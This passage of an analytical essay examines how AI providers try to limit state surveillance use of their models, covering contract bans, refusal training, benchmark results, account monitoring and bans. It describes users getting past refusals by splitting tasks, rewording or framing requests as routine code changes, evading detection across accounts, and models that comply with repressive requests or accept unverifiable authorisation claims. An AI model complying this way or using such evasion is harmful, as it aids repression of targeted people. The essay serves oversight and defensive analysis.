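If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. But its classifiers still have to detect surveillance of Americans from the requests. A request to summarise one phone's movements looks the same whether the owner is a foreign spy or an American teacher. The model may have no information about the owner's nationality, the source of the data, or whether the agency is making the same request about a million other phones. The software could detect mass requests by counting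 them, unless the agency does most of the work in another system and sends OpenAI only the results.

Critics have focused on the wording. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the original text left legitimate questions unanswered about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. He thought the revision addressed them, but added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled messaging about the additions only raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

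Several phrases in the new clauses could matter in a dispute:

- "Intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave out Americans whose messages an agency collects while it targets a foreigner. The agency could then argue that a model's analysis of those messages is incidental too.
- "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the laws add to the ban or that they define it. On the second reading, anything lawful is allowed, and the addition changes little.
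- "Surveillance" and "monitoring" have no definition in the published text. An agency might argue that a single analysis of data it already holds is neither.

The clause on purchased data counts against the second reading, because it would have little purpose if it banned only what was already illegal. A court might well accept that argument, but it would have to hear a case first, and a person whose data goes through a classified system is unlikely to find out.

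OpenAI also says that later changes in the law will not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published clauses make that clear only for the directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite with the date of a particular version. They cite the surveillance laws with their original years, such as 1947 and 1978, but lawyers normally do this even after Congress has amended a law, so the years don't show which version applies. Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer. Notebookcheck points out that OpenAI's summary omits the contract's value, the models it covers and the scale of the rollout.

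### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A cloud company can miss a large surveillance project by a customer it knows well, as Microsoft did in Israel. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system had been running since 2022 and took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

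Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military months earlier. In May 2025, it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli military did in clouds run by other companies.

After the August report, Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review. The reviewers examined financial records, internal documents, emails and staff messages, but did not open the customer's data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the reporting, showing that Israel's defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the *Guardian* and said that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

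The amount of data alone might have raised questions earlier. The journalists reported that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. A company that bills for storage knows how much data a customer holds, but the total doesn't show whether the files are phone calls, satellite images or backups. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but it lacked the evidence to enforce them.

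On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It did not name the AI services, so the case is better evidence about cloud customers than about general-purpose models. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including cybersecurity work. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The unit therefore probably kept its recordings when Microsoft withdrew the services.

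### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know about these deals through disclosures that the contracts did not provide for. The lawsuits made Anthropic's emails and sworn statements public, leaks exposed the Israeli project, and OpenAI published clauses under public pressure. The table separates what this evidence can establish from what still depends on the word of the provider or the agency.

| Contract term | What outsiders can check | What rests on trust |
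|---|---|---|
| Ban on domestic surveillance | The wording, if either side publishes it | How the agency interprets it and whether users obey it |
| Cloud-only hosting | Security approvals and court records may show which platforms host the model | Whether the agency moves results into other systems |
| Monitoring by the provider | Whether the provider says it has access, and whether sworn evidence supports this | What the classifiers flag and whether anyone follows up |
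| Cleared staff | Usually nothing beyond the provider's announcement | Which work they see and whether they can object |
| Right to end the service | Whether the provider has announced a withdrawal | Whether it would act against a large customer without publicity |

The wording of a contract is the easiest thing to check but often the least informative. Anthropic's contract, for example, contained a clear ban, but the company could not monitor compliance with it. Monitoring by the provider would be more informative, but on a classified network the public has to trust the company to report on its own customer. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that such layers of opacity will severely hinder efforts to understand how military AI affects people in war.

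An inspector with a security clearance and no stake in the contract could close part of this gap by sampling the logs, comparing them with the ban and reporting the number of breaches without revealing the operations. Existing oversight bodies, such as the department's inspector general and the intelligence committees in Congress, might do this. The clauses OpenAI published do not give an outside body access to the logs or require anyone to report breaches to the public.

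## What refusals can prevent

A provider that cannot read an agency's logs may still have trained its model to decline certain requests. A refusal takes effect before the user receives any file or code, and it doesn't require anyone to discover the misuse first. How much misuse refusals prevent depends on whether the purpose is clear from the request and on what other tools the user has.

### How a model comes to refuse

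A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. At that stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The provider then trains it to act as an assistant. People or other models write and rank answers to sample requests, including harmful ones, and training makes the better answers more likely. A provider can also write down principles and have a model judge answers by them, which produces far more examples than people could write. Anthropic publishes its principles for Claude as a "constitution". The finished model has a learned tendency to decline requests like those it was trained to decline, and doesn't look up a rule for each request, so the same request in different words can get a different answer.

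The company that runs an application can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how the model handled harmful requests in seven languages from 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the answers gave no help with the harm. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website, the figure was 99.53%, so harmful answers fell from about 53 in every 1,000 to about 5. These figures average all 16 areas, and the rate for surveillance may be quite different. In longer conversations about tracking and surveillance, the model without a system prompt did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

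Developers who connect their own software to a model write their own system prompt, which may omit safety instructions or even encourage harmful behavior. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian tendencies with questionnaires, decision scenarios and realistic tasks. A simple authoritarian system prompt made these tendencies much stronger, and only two models resisted this effect. A contractor that builds an application for a security agency therefore has some control over whether the model refuses.

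Classifiers run separately from the model. They read the request or the reply and can block it, so a user who persuades the model to answer may still not receive the answer. Anthropic uses extra classifiers with Fable 5.1 in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and accepts that the cybersecurity classifiers will also block some harmless work.

### Why surveillance is harder to refuse than a weapon recipe

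Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and very few people need them for their work, so a provider can refuse nearly the whole subject with little effect on legitimate users. Surveillance has no equivalent set of instructions. A program that collects new posts from a list of accounts can serve a newsroom, a shop or a secret police desk, and the translation of an activist's speech is the same for a supporter and an intelligence officer. Whether the work does harm depends on who is on the list, what the law allows and what the reader of the output can do to those people, and the conversation often contains none of this information.

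A model cannot verify what a user says the work is for. An intelligence officer can claim to be a researcher, and a real researcher cannot prove it in a chat. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Opus 5. A provider can vet customers outside the conversation, as Anthropic does for life scientists who want looser limits in biology. Vetting helps less with police, because confirming an officer's identity does not show whether a particular search is lawful and proportionate, which is usually what is in doubt.

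A model can sometimes help develop a method but refuse to use it on real people. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 5 built a scheme for profiling people when asked but declined to classify actual social media posts with it. That is a sensible place to stop, since a scholar of propaganda might want the scheme for research. But the user keeps the scheme and could apply it with a less restrictive model.

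### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a rare account of what a user did after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

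Under the user's draft plan, operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration, stir up anger over the cost of living, and accuse her of far-right leanings. They would also draw public attention to US tariffs and post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped for a while.

At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. It covered five of the six parts, all but Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had launched a set of hashtags and asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI then found one of the hashtags on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, alongside memes that matched the plan. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account listed four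 of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators had probably used another company's model.

The user described the campaign as part of a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to the user, 300 operators worked on the programme in the user's province alone, with similar teams elsewhere. Together they allegedly ran thousands of accounts and published millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones. The teams relied mainly on models they ran locally, and one monthly report mentioned trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm these claims.

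OpenAI could find only a tiny audience for the campaign. By 28 November, none of the videos on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically got no reaction, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed some of the material, because the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, by the user's count. The wider programme also got little engagement. The user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

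The refusal does not explain this failure. The campaign against Takaichi lacked accounts that anyone followed, and a better plan from ChatGPT would not have supplied them. Another case in the same OpenAI report shows that the text itself may matter little. A Russian operation had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 on an account with 827.

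Audience size is also the wrong measure for much of the programme, because a threat needs to reach only one person. The user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Chinese operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that public statements had broken the law.

The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning and delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. But the user also had ChatGPT edit regular status reports on the operations, and OpenAI learned about the programme from those reports. If the model had refused to edit them, the officials would have lost its help with editing, and OpenAI would have had little more than one rejected plan to go on.

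### Refusals in Anthropic's cases

In a case Anthropic labels GTG-30006, an Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build spyware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. The operator disguised the pages as tools for getting around censorship and as a Persian-language news brand, and designed them to deliver malicious content only to visitors with Iranian internet addresses. The spyware could take screenshots and record what a person typed into Telegram. Anthropic does not attribute the operation to the Iranian government, but people who look for anti-censorship tools are an obvious target for a government.

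Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests. Anthropic does not give the total, so the sample may have been very small. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks, and Claude still contributed to the spyware and the fake login pages.

A 90% refusal rate also prevents less misuse than it seems to when a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a user would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower if the model refuses every close variant after recognising a harmful purpose, or higher if the user learns what to leave out.

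The table compares this case with the others in which Anthropic described how Claude's refusals performed.

| Case | What Claude refused | What it did anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware aimed at people in Iran (GTG-30006) | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the same project |
| Iranian security units (GTG-34007) | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many requests for surveillance software |
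| Chinese police academy student (GTG-14021) | The first request for a "stability maintenance" report | Guidance naming 10 citizens, after further prompting |
| Another Chinese account in the same group (GTG-14021) | Nothing that Anthropic reports | Complied over many sessions without intervention |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria (GTG-14010) | Covert interrogation and fake personas on a large scale | Profiles, recruitment messages and translation |

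Claude did best when the request described the harm. In the Iranian security case, the refusals prevented only the smaller part of the problem. Refusing to write a profile protects one person for as long as the unit has no other way to write it, whereas a tool that harvests identities can supply thousands of files. The police academy student's case is more worrying, because the report's purpose was plain from the start and Claude had already recognised it once.

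Anthropic mentions no refusals in its accounts of the Malian phone surveillance platform, the religious affairs desk and the daily briefings for Chinese officials, though Claude may have refused some requests there too. But in the last two operations, users told Claude in its instructions that they were monitoring dissidents or religious minorities for the state, so the problem was not always a hidden purpose.

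These cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are. Anthropic investigated users who had obtained enough help from Claude to leave evidence. An officer who gave up after one refusal would be unlikely to appear in a threat report, and nobody knows how many such officers there are.

### Tests of models on repressive requests

Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers choose the requests and count all the answers. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of historical authoritarian governments. The scenarios included mass surveillance, disinformation and the targeting of a company's critics. Some prompts asked for help outright. Others used euphemisms, spread the request over several messages, or asked for a routine change to software that was plainly part of a repressive system. Other language models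 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as resistance. Hall had not yet checked the scores against human ratings.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the requests were framed as software changes, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 repaired a social credit database and improved a system for flagging content that criticised officials. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their work.

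These results closely match the Iranian security case. Training can fix part of the weakness, because the surrounding code in Hall's scenarios made the purpose clear and a provider can train a model to recognize it. Free Systems, the newsletter in which Hall published the test, reports that Anthropic has since used the test to train and evaluate Claude, and that Opus 4.8 improved on it. A later version of the test has 103 scenarios kept out of training, some of them well disguised. Claude Fable 5 resisted 94 of the 103 (91.3%), according to *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post. Training cannot help when the code contains no sign of its purpose.

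Much depends on which requests a test includes. Working with Nicholas Vincent, Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plain requests to the version of ChatGPT that a first-time visitor gets without logging in. The final tests took place in May 2026, and a person reviewed every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 requests, or 60%. The rates varied widely by subject:

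- Six of seven requests for planning physical surveillance, such as camera networks, got help.
- All four requests that combined several surveillance functions got help.
- Four of 11 requests about disinformation and censorship got help.
- Two of seven requests for automated monitoring with little human review got help.

With groups this small, one different answer can move a rate by 9 to 25 percentage points. Hussain also developed the requests partly through trial runs on ChatGPT and did not mean them as a representative sample. The 60% total is not a failure rate either, because some requests, such as a plan for city cameras or a system that detects tired drivers, could come from a council or a haulage company, so refusing them would often be wrong. Others were much harder to excuse, including one for hidden microphones in an apartment. A refusal could still include help. When asked about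 suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to help identify dissidents and then described how such a system would combine its sources of data.

ChatGPT also wrote code that searches a folder of pictures for a matching face. Hussain did not test whether ChatGPT would name a stranger in a photograph. A refusal would offer little protection against a user who has the code, because the matching program can run on the user's machine without a general-purpose model.

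*SocialHarmBench* takes a narrower approach, with 585 prompts about surveillance, propaganda and other political harms in 34 countries. According to Hussain, it leaves out requests that could plausibly be innocent. Its scores are easier to interpret as a result, because every harmful answer is a failure, but the benchmark also misses most of a surveillance engineer's everyday requests.

Models also seem to comply with propaganda requests fairly often. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers using more than 2,100 real information operations linked to authoritarian states. Most helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made a claim more harmful than the original, while others complied but toned it down. A count of refusals would not show that difference.

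A procurement officer should not rely on these figures for long. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages to track refusals and found that they varied between models and over time, often under rules the companies had not disclosed. A test is evidence about only one version of a model with one set of instructions, so the officer would need to repeat it on the system the agency will use.

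### What stricter refusals would cost

Models already refuse more often when asked to criticise repressive governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, so no local law required the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law on insulting the monarchy.

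The Board used few prompts and could not determine the cause, which might lie in the training data, the later training, or filters around the model. Its result still suggests a risk in refusing requests by topic. A model that treats protest in Iran as a dangerous subject will refuse to help protest organisers as well as the police, and the organisers are more likely than the police to have only a free chatbot.

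Investigators need many of the techniques used in surveillance. OpenAI connected the Takaichi campaign to earlier attacks on dissidents through a single X account, which had posted the campaign's hashtag and, ten months earlier, insults against both the dissident behind the "Teacher Li" account and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. A model that refused to go through an account's past posts would hinder similar investigations. Reporters tracing the members of a militia and human rights groups identifying the officers at a massacre also compile files on people without their consent.

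Legitimate users far outnumber secret police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider gets a million requests a day to collect or compare information about people, and 1,000 of them serve repression. A stricter rule that stops 80% of those and refuses 2% of the rest would block 800 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 25 legitimate requests for each harmful one. A police agency that is refused can try again or switch to an open-weight model, while a freelance journalist on a deadline may give up.

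Anthropic measured a much lower rate of refusals for harmless requests in its own tests. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests without a system prompt and 0.34% with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website. On average, then, the system prompt prevented many more harmful answers than harmless ones. But Anthropic chose the harmless requests, and they covered all 16 policy areas. The error rate could be much higher for a reporter who wants a profile of a police commander, because such a profile looks a lot like the files in the threat reports. Some refusals are also hard to notice because the model answers only part of the question without indicating that anything is missing, so a journalist may think the answer is complete.

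Lawful police work raises a similar problem. A detective with a warrant may need a model to translate a suspect's messages and list the people the suspect met, but the model cannot authenticate the warrant. Refusals can also harm the provider. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests.

In Hall's account of the wider disagreement, one side holds that powerful models will become tools of repression unless providers train them to resist. The other questions a company's authority to decide that a government's "citizen engagement scoring" is authoritarian, since the term could also describe ordinary administration. Hall thinks both are partly right, and wants models to recognise what they are helping to build, and laws, regulators and contracts to determine what should happen next.

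Models could refuse some requests more firmly, including after the user rewords them, with little harm to legitimate users. Almost no journalist or honest detective needs a plan to stop named citizens from petitioning the government, or a ranking of exiles by how easily someone could pressure them through their families. Being equally strict about general tools for collecting posts and matching accounts would mostly hurt people who have fewer alternatives than a state does.

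## What usage monitoring can catch, and what follows

When a model answers a request it should have refused, the provider usually has a record of the exchange. Usage monitoring searches these records for misuse. It can reveal a purpose that no single request shows, such as tracking the same exiles through daily reports, but often only after the model has done some of the work. Providers can't do this monitoring without access to the records, which they lack when a model runs locally and may lack on a classified network.

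### From single exchanges to an account's history

Classifiers do the initial sorting. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as Claude models prompted or specially trained to recognise particular violations. Several of them check a conversation in real time. If one detects a likely violation, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. The classifiers process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each check therefore has to use little compute, and even a small error rate affects many harmless conversations.

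A classifier that sees one exchange has much the same difficulty as the model that had to decide whether to refuse. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. Scoring each click separately doesn't help, because each one looks harmless. The Anthropic researchers therefore have a model review an account's history in steps:

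1. The model condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens about the user's intent, any real-world results and details such as the languages used.
2. It reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how the account uses Claude.
3. It gives the account a harm rating based on written definitions and examples. Its instructions also tell it to flag overtly harmful use that the definitions leave out.
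4. A human reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others.

Summarizing an account's activity over time suits cases like the Chinese operation that wrote daily briefings for officials. One day's request looks like ordinary office work, but a month of activity summaries would show an account being used to list dissidents every morning and recommend action only a state could take.

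Anthropic staff compared the summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. These figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, and they measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of abusers the system finds. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen was a little advertising spam, so we can learn almost nothing about state surveillance from their results. In August 2025, Anthropic said it used the method to monitor computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity.

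### Links between accounts and tips from outside

An agency can spread its work over many accounts, so that even the full history of any one account looks innocent. Anthropic's Clio tool finds patterns across users by grouping conversations by topic. *Clio* (2024) reports that the company has used it to detect coordinated misuse that was invisible in individual conversations. The paper's published results exclude business customers and everyone who connects software to Claude through its programming interface, so outsiders can't tell from them how well the method works on traffic from surveillance vendors and contractors.

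Investigators also look for technical links. Anthropic found that users in two of the three Chinese "stability maintenance" cases had connected through the same commercial VPN exit node, the server where customers' traffic joins the open internet. Unrelated customers share these servers, so this is weak evidence unless something else also matches, such as a report template. Shared infrastructure also led Anthropic to a second group of accounts behind the daily briefings, and it linked them to the same operator with high confidence.

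The account holder may not be the person using the account. In a criminal case in the same report, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to run further attacks through Claude. A provider that looked only at the registered name would have blamed the victim of the theft.

Outside tips make the search much easier because investigators start with a name or address instead of millions of accounts. OpenAI connected some Chinese-language accounts to hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. In at least one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic compares its records with industry reports and watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. It also looks for spikes in an account's activity, though this is less useful for catching an office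 that files the same report every day.

### Attribution

A provider can ban an account for breaking its rules without knowing who is behind it, but it needs to know more before it accuses a government or warns the people named in a file. Anthropic rates its confidence as low, medium or high, and is often more confident that two accounts are linked than it is about who employs their users.

The sophistication of a hacking operation used to help investigators identify who was behind it, since only well-funded groups could run a complex one. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because AI lets individuals do work that once took a team. Surveillance investigators have the same problem. Lakana 360, Mali's national platform, looks like the product of a large contractor, but one consultant built it.

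Users' wording is a better clue, though a private contractor that writes for the police every day will use the same words as a police officer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked, in terms typical of China's public security system, for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and police incidents. They also produced posts harassing dissidents and called their own accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI concluded that they probably supported the Communist Party's interests but could not identify their employer.

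### What gave the documented users away

Most of the published cases contain evidence that the users supplied themselves. CyberScoop reported in February 2026 that the status reports that exposed China's "cyber special operations" came from a single account. The June 2026 report describes another team that uploaded a document about its methods for influencing public opinion and evading detection by social media platforms. OpenAI concluded that the team probably worked at a private technology company with provincial government clients. Anthropic's cases include a user who admitted to working for the Chinese state and an office that wrote its own manual.

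Routine use was another clue. A private person might ask about Falun Gong once, but would be unlikely to fill in the same template about its practitioners every day, as the religious affairs desk did.

Public material can confirm what an account did. OpenAI found comments and images generated by its models in posts on X from accounts that looked fake. This kind of confirmation is rare for surveillance, because the files usually stay inside the agency. Investigators can sometimes match a system's design to a leaked document instead, as Anthropic did with a brochure from the vendor S2T.

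Careless users leave a disproportionate share of these clues. Someone who gives the model no official role, shares no internal documents and asks for small pieces of ordinary work leaves much less to find. Several weapons developers in Anthropic's report and the Iranian operator who built spyware and phishing pages split their work between sessions for this reason.

### The detection arithmetic

State surveillance users are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags other people. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, 200 of them held by state surveillance users. A classifier catches 80% of the 200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 160 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. At 15 minutes per account, one person would need about 318 eight-hour days to check them all.

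The provider therefore adds a review based on summaries of each flagged account's history. If the review keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 144 of the 200 state users and 100 other people remain flagged, and the provider has missed the other 56 state users. About 59% of the remaining flags are correct, which is high enough to justify careful human investigation but far too low for automatic bans.

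Now suppose the operators hide their purpose better, and the classifier catches only 20% of them. It flags 40 state users and the same 10,000 others. After review, 36 state users and 100 others remain flagged. The provider misses 164 state users, and about three in four of the remaining flags are wrong. Even a perfect review would find only 40 state users, because reviewers see only the accounts that the classifier flags.

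### Flagging combinations of tasks

In their October 2026 commentary, the Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk and colleagues proposed that providers instead use the classifier to flag a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of people's vulnerabilities and inference of their political leanings, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an English summary by the anoni.net community. Together these tasks can indicate transnational repression, even if the user avoids the obvious words.

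The results depend heavily on how many of the four tasks an account must perform before the provider flags it. The table shows the results of three versions of the rule for the same 10 million accounts. The rates are again invented. The three versions catch 75%, 50% and 15% of the state users and wrongly flag 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.001% of everyone else. As before, the review keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

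| Tasks required | State users flagged | Others flagged | State users left after review | Others left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 150 | 50,000 | 135 | 500 |
| Any three | 100 | 2,000 | 90 | 20 |
| All four | 30 | 100 | 27 | 1 |

On these numbers, requiring three tasks works far better than the classifier that caught 20%. The provider finds 90 state users instead of 36, and 20 other people remain under suspicion instead of 100. Requiring all four tasks leaves almost no one else under suspicion but misses 173 of the 200 state users.

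The documented cases also suggest that requiring all four activities would be too strict. The operator who recruited informants in Syria did all four, including locating individuals. The S2T platform monitored social media and inferred locations and political leanings, but Anthropic does not describe it as looking for personal vulnerabilities. The Iranian unit that searched tweets for opposition accounts mainly monitored posts and inferred political views. A rule based on what a model does with personal data could also miss the Qom unit, which had Claude write tools and used them elsewhere.

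A rule that requires three tasks could also flag legitimate users. An election campaign may monitor social media, estimate which district people live in and infer how they will vote, the same three tasks performed on the S2T platform. Reporters investigating a militia and aid workers looking for families in danger could trigger the rule too.

These users are harder to clear than accounts that an ordinary classifier flags by random error, because their work does resemble surveillance. If the review left 20% of them flagged instead of 1%, the three-task rule would leave 400 innocent accounts alongside the 90 state users, and only 18% of the remaining flags would be correct. A reviewer would then need other evidence to tell the two groups apart, such as fake personas, instructions to recruit informants or reports addressed to a security agency.

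The proposal is still good, particularly for reviewing an account's history, where the tasks may appear weeks apart. It should supplement the search for official language, not replace it, because several of the Chinese operations used that language openly. Providers may already do some of this, since the instructions for Anthropic's summaries can describe any pattern of use. An agency can defeat the rule by giving each task to a different account, so the provider also has to link accounts.

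Pundyk and colleagues also want transnational repression to have its own category, separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations. This would make it easier to compare companies' reports and to assign investigators who know the communities at risk. In practice, the categories overlap. For example, the police accounts in Anthropic's "stability maintenance" cases covered local petitioners as well as exiles.

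### What a ban achieves

A ban stops the account from getting more help, but the user keeps everything the model has already produced. How much a ban disrupts an operation therefore depends on what help the operation still needs. The recruiter in Syria relied on Claude to translate replies during conversations, so losing it could interrupt those conversations until a translator or another model took over. In Mali, the platform was already finished and kept running after the ban.

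Between these extremes are offices that use the model to write reports. They can move their templates, source lists and instructions to another model with few changes, because these are ordinary text. The state security bureau's manual, written to teach colleagues how to use Claude, would also help them switch to another model. The replacement might write worse Chinese or misread more articles, but a bureau whose superiors expect a briefing each morning would probably accept that.

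Banned users can also come back. Anthropic and OpenAI found users who reached their services through VPNs despite regional restrictions. The Iranian spyware developer used free accounts across 16 organisations, each with a single operator, so losing one mattered little. In OpenAI's June report, the operators' work reports recommended keeping backup accounts on Facebook and separating the accounts' activities to hide their coordination. The same habits would help them on any service, though OpenAI quotes no instructions for returning to ChatGPT.

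Providers respond by looking for the user's habits as well as the account name. Anthropic tracks what it calls the digital signatures of several groups, and has built detections around the behaviour of the operator who worked for UAE officials. It does not say how many banned users returned or how quickly it found them, so outsiders cannot judge how well this works. Tracking is easier when a returning user reuses the same templates than when the agency gives the work to another contractor.

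Some users already work with several models. In October 2025, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to the group behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI's ban may have driven the group to Claude, or the group may have used both companies' models from the start. Chinese operators also have local models, as the programme of cyber special operations did.

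A ban does the most good when it comes early and the operator has few alternatives. Anthropic caught the S2T platform at the pilot stage, but the ban may only have delayed the vendor, which could finish the platform with another model.

Providers such as Anthropic can also take milder steps, such as warning users or restricting some functions, which makes sense when a flag is uncertain. But a warning gives a state operator time to save material and open new accounts. If the provider instead delays action while investigators map the network, the model keeps helping the operator unless the provider quietly limits its answers.

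### Sharing information and preserving evidence

When one company shares what it discovers, other companies can ban the same operation. OpenAI made the A2Z connection only after reading Anthropic's published report. Anthropic says it gives identifiers, such as account names and internet addresses, to industry partners when an operation extends beyond its own service. It shared S2T's indicators with partners that track the surveillance industry. A social network that receives them could remove the fake accounts even if the vendor's platform keeps running.

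Identifiers go out of date quickly when operators change addresses. Descriptions of methods stay useful longer, but operators can also learn from them what to avoid. Sharing this information has little effect on a model that an agency runs itself, although a social network can still block the accounts that collect the data.

Reporting to authorities helps only if there is an authority willing and able to protect the victims. Canadian police could warn the organisers of the Vancouver march that Chinese state security had asked about its route. But Malian citizens cannot expect a report to their government to help them, because its own intelligence service ordered the surveillance. Anthropic gave government authorities intelligence about an Iranian account that tracked US warships and also worked on domestic surveillance software. That helps the US Navy, but it is less clear what any authority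 could do for drivers in Iran.

The evidence may matter years later. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* reports that digital repression has led to physical harm in cases that prompted lawsuits and criminal investigations. The Citizen Lab researchers therefore want providers to keep detailed records of incidents, including the information used for attribution. A record of who requested a file, and when, could connect the file to a later threat or arrest.

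These records are themselves dangerous because they contain the names, relationships and weaknesses that the agency collected. A leak or an overly broad court order could expose the victims again. Keeping every conversation as possible evidence would expose far more people than it could help. A provider could limit the risk by preserving only confirmed cases, encrypting them, separating the victims' data from the evidence about the operator and setting a deletion date. The researchers acknowledge that the law on what to keep varies by country and remains disputed.

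### Warning the people in the files

Google and Apple already warn users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. Google warns of attempts to get into a user's account, and Apple warns of sophisticated spyware aimed at a user's devices. Both companies know how to reach the user, who is their customer, and the user can then secure the account or have the device examined.

When an AI provider finds surveillance, its customer is usually the person doing it. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* notes that the target may never have used the service. The customer's file on the target may contain a name and a social media handle but no safe way to make contact. Changing a password also doesn't help someone whose public posts are in the file.

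| | Google or Apple | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| What the company sees | An attack on its user's account or device | A request for information or software aimed at someone else |
| How it can reach the target | Through the user's account | Perhaps through a community group or a public contact address |
| What the target can do | Secure the account or device | Change event plans, warn relatives, treat unexpected approaches with suspicion |

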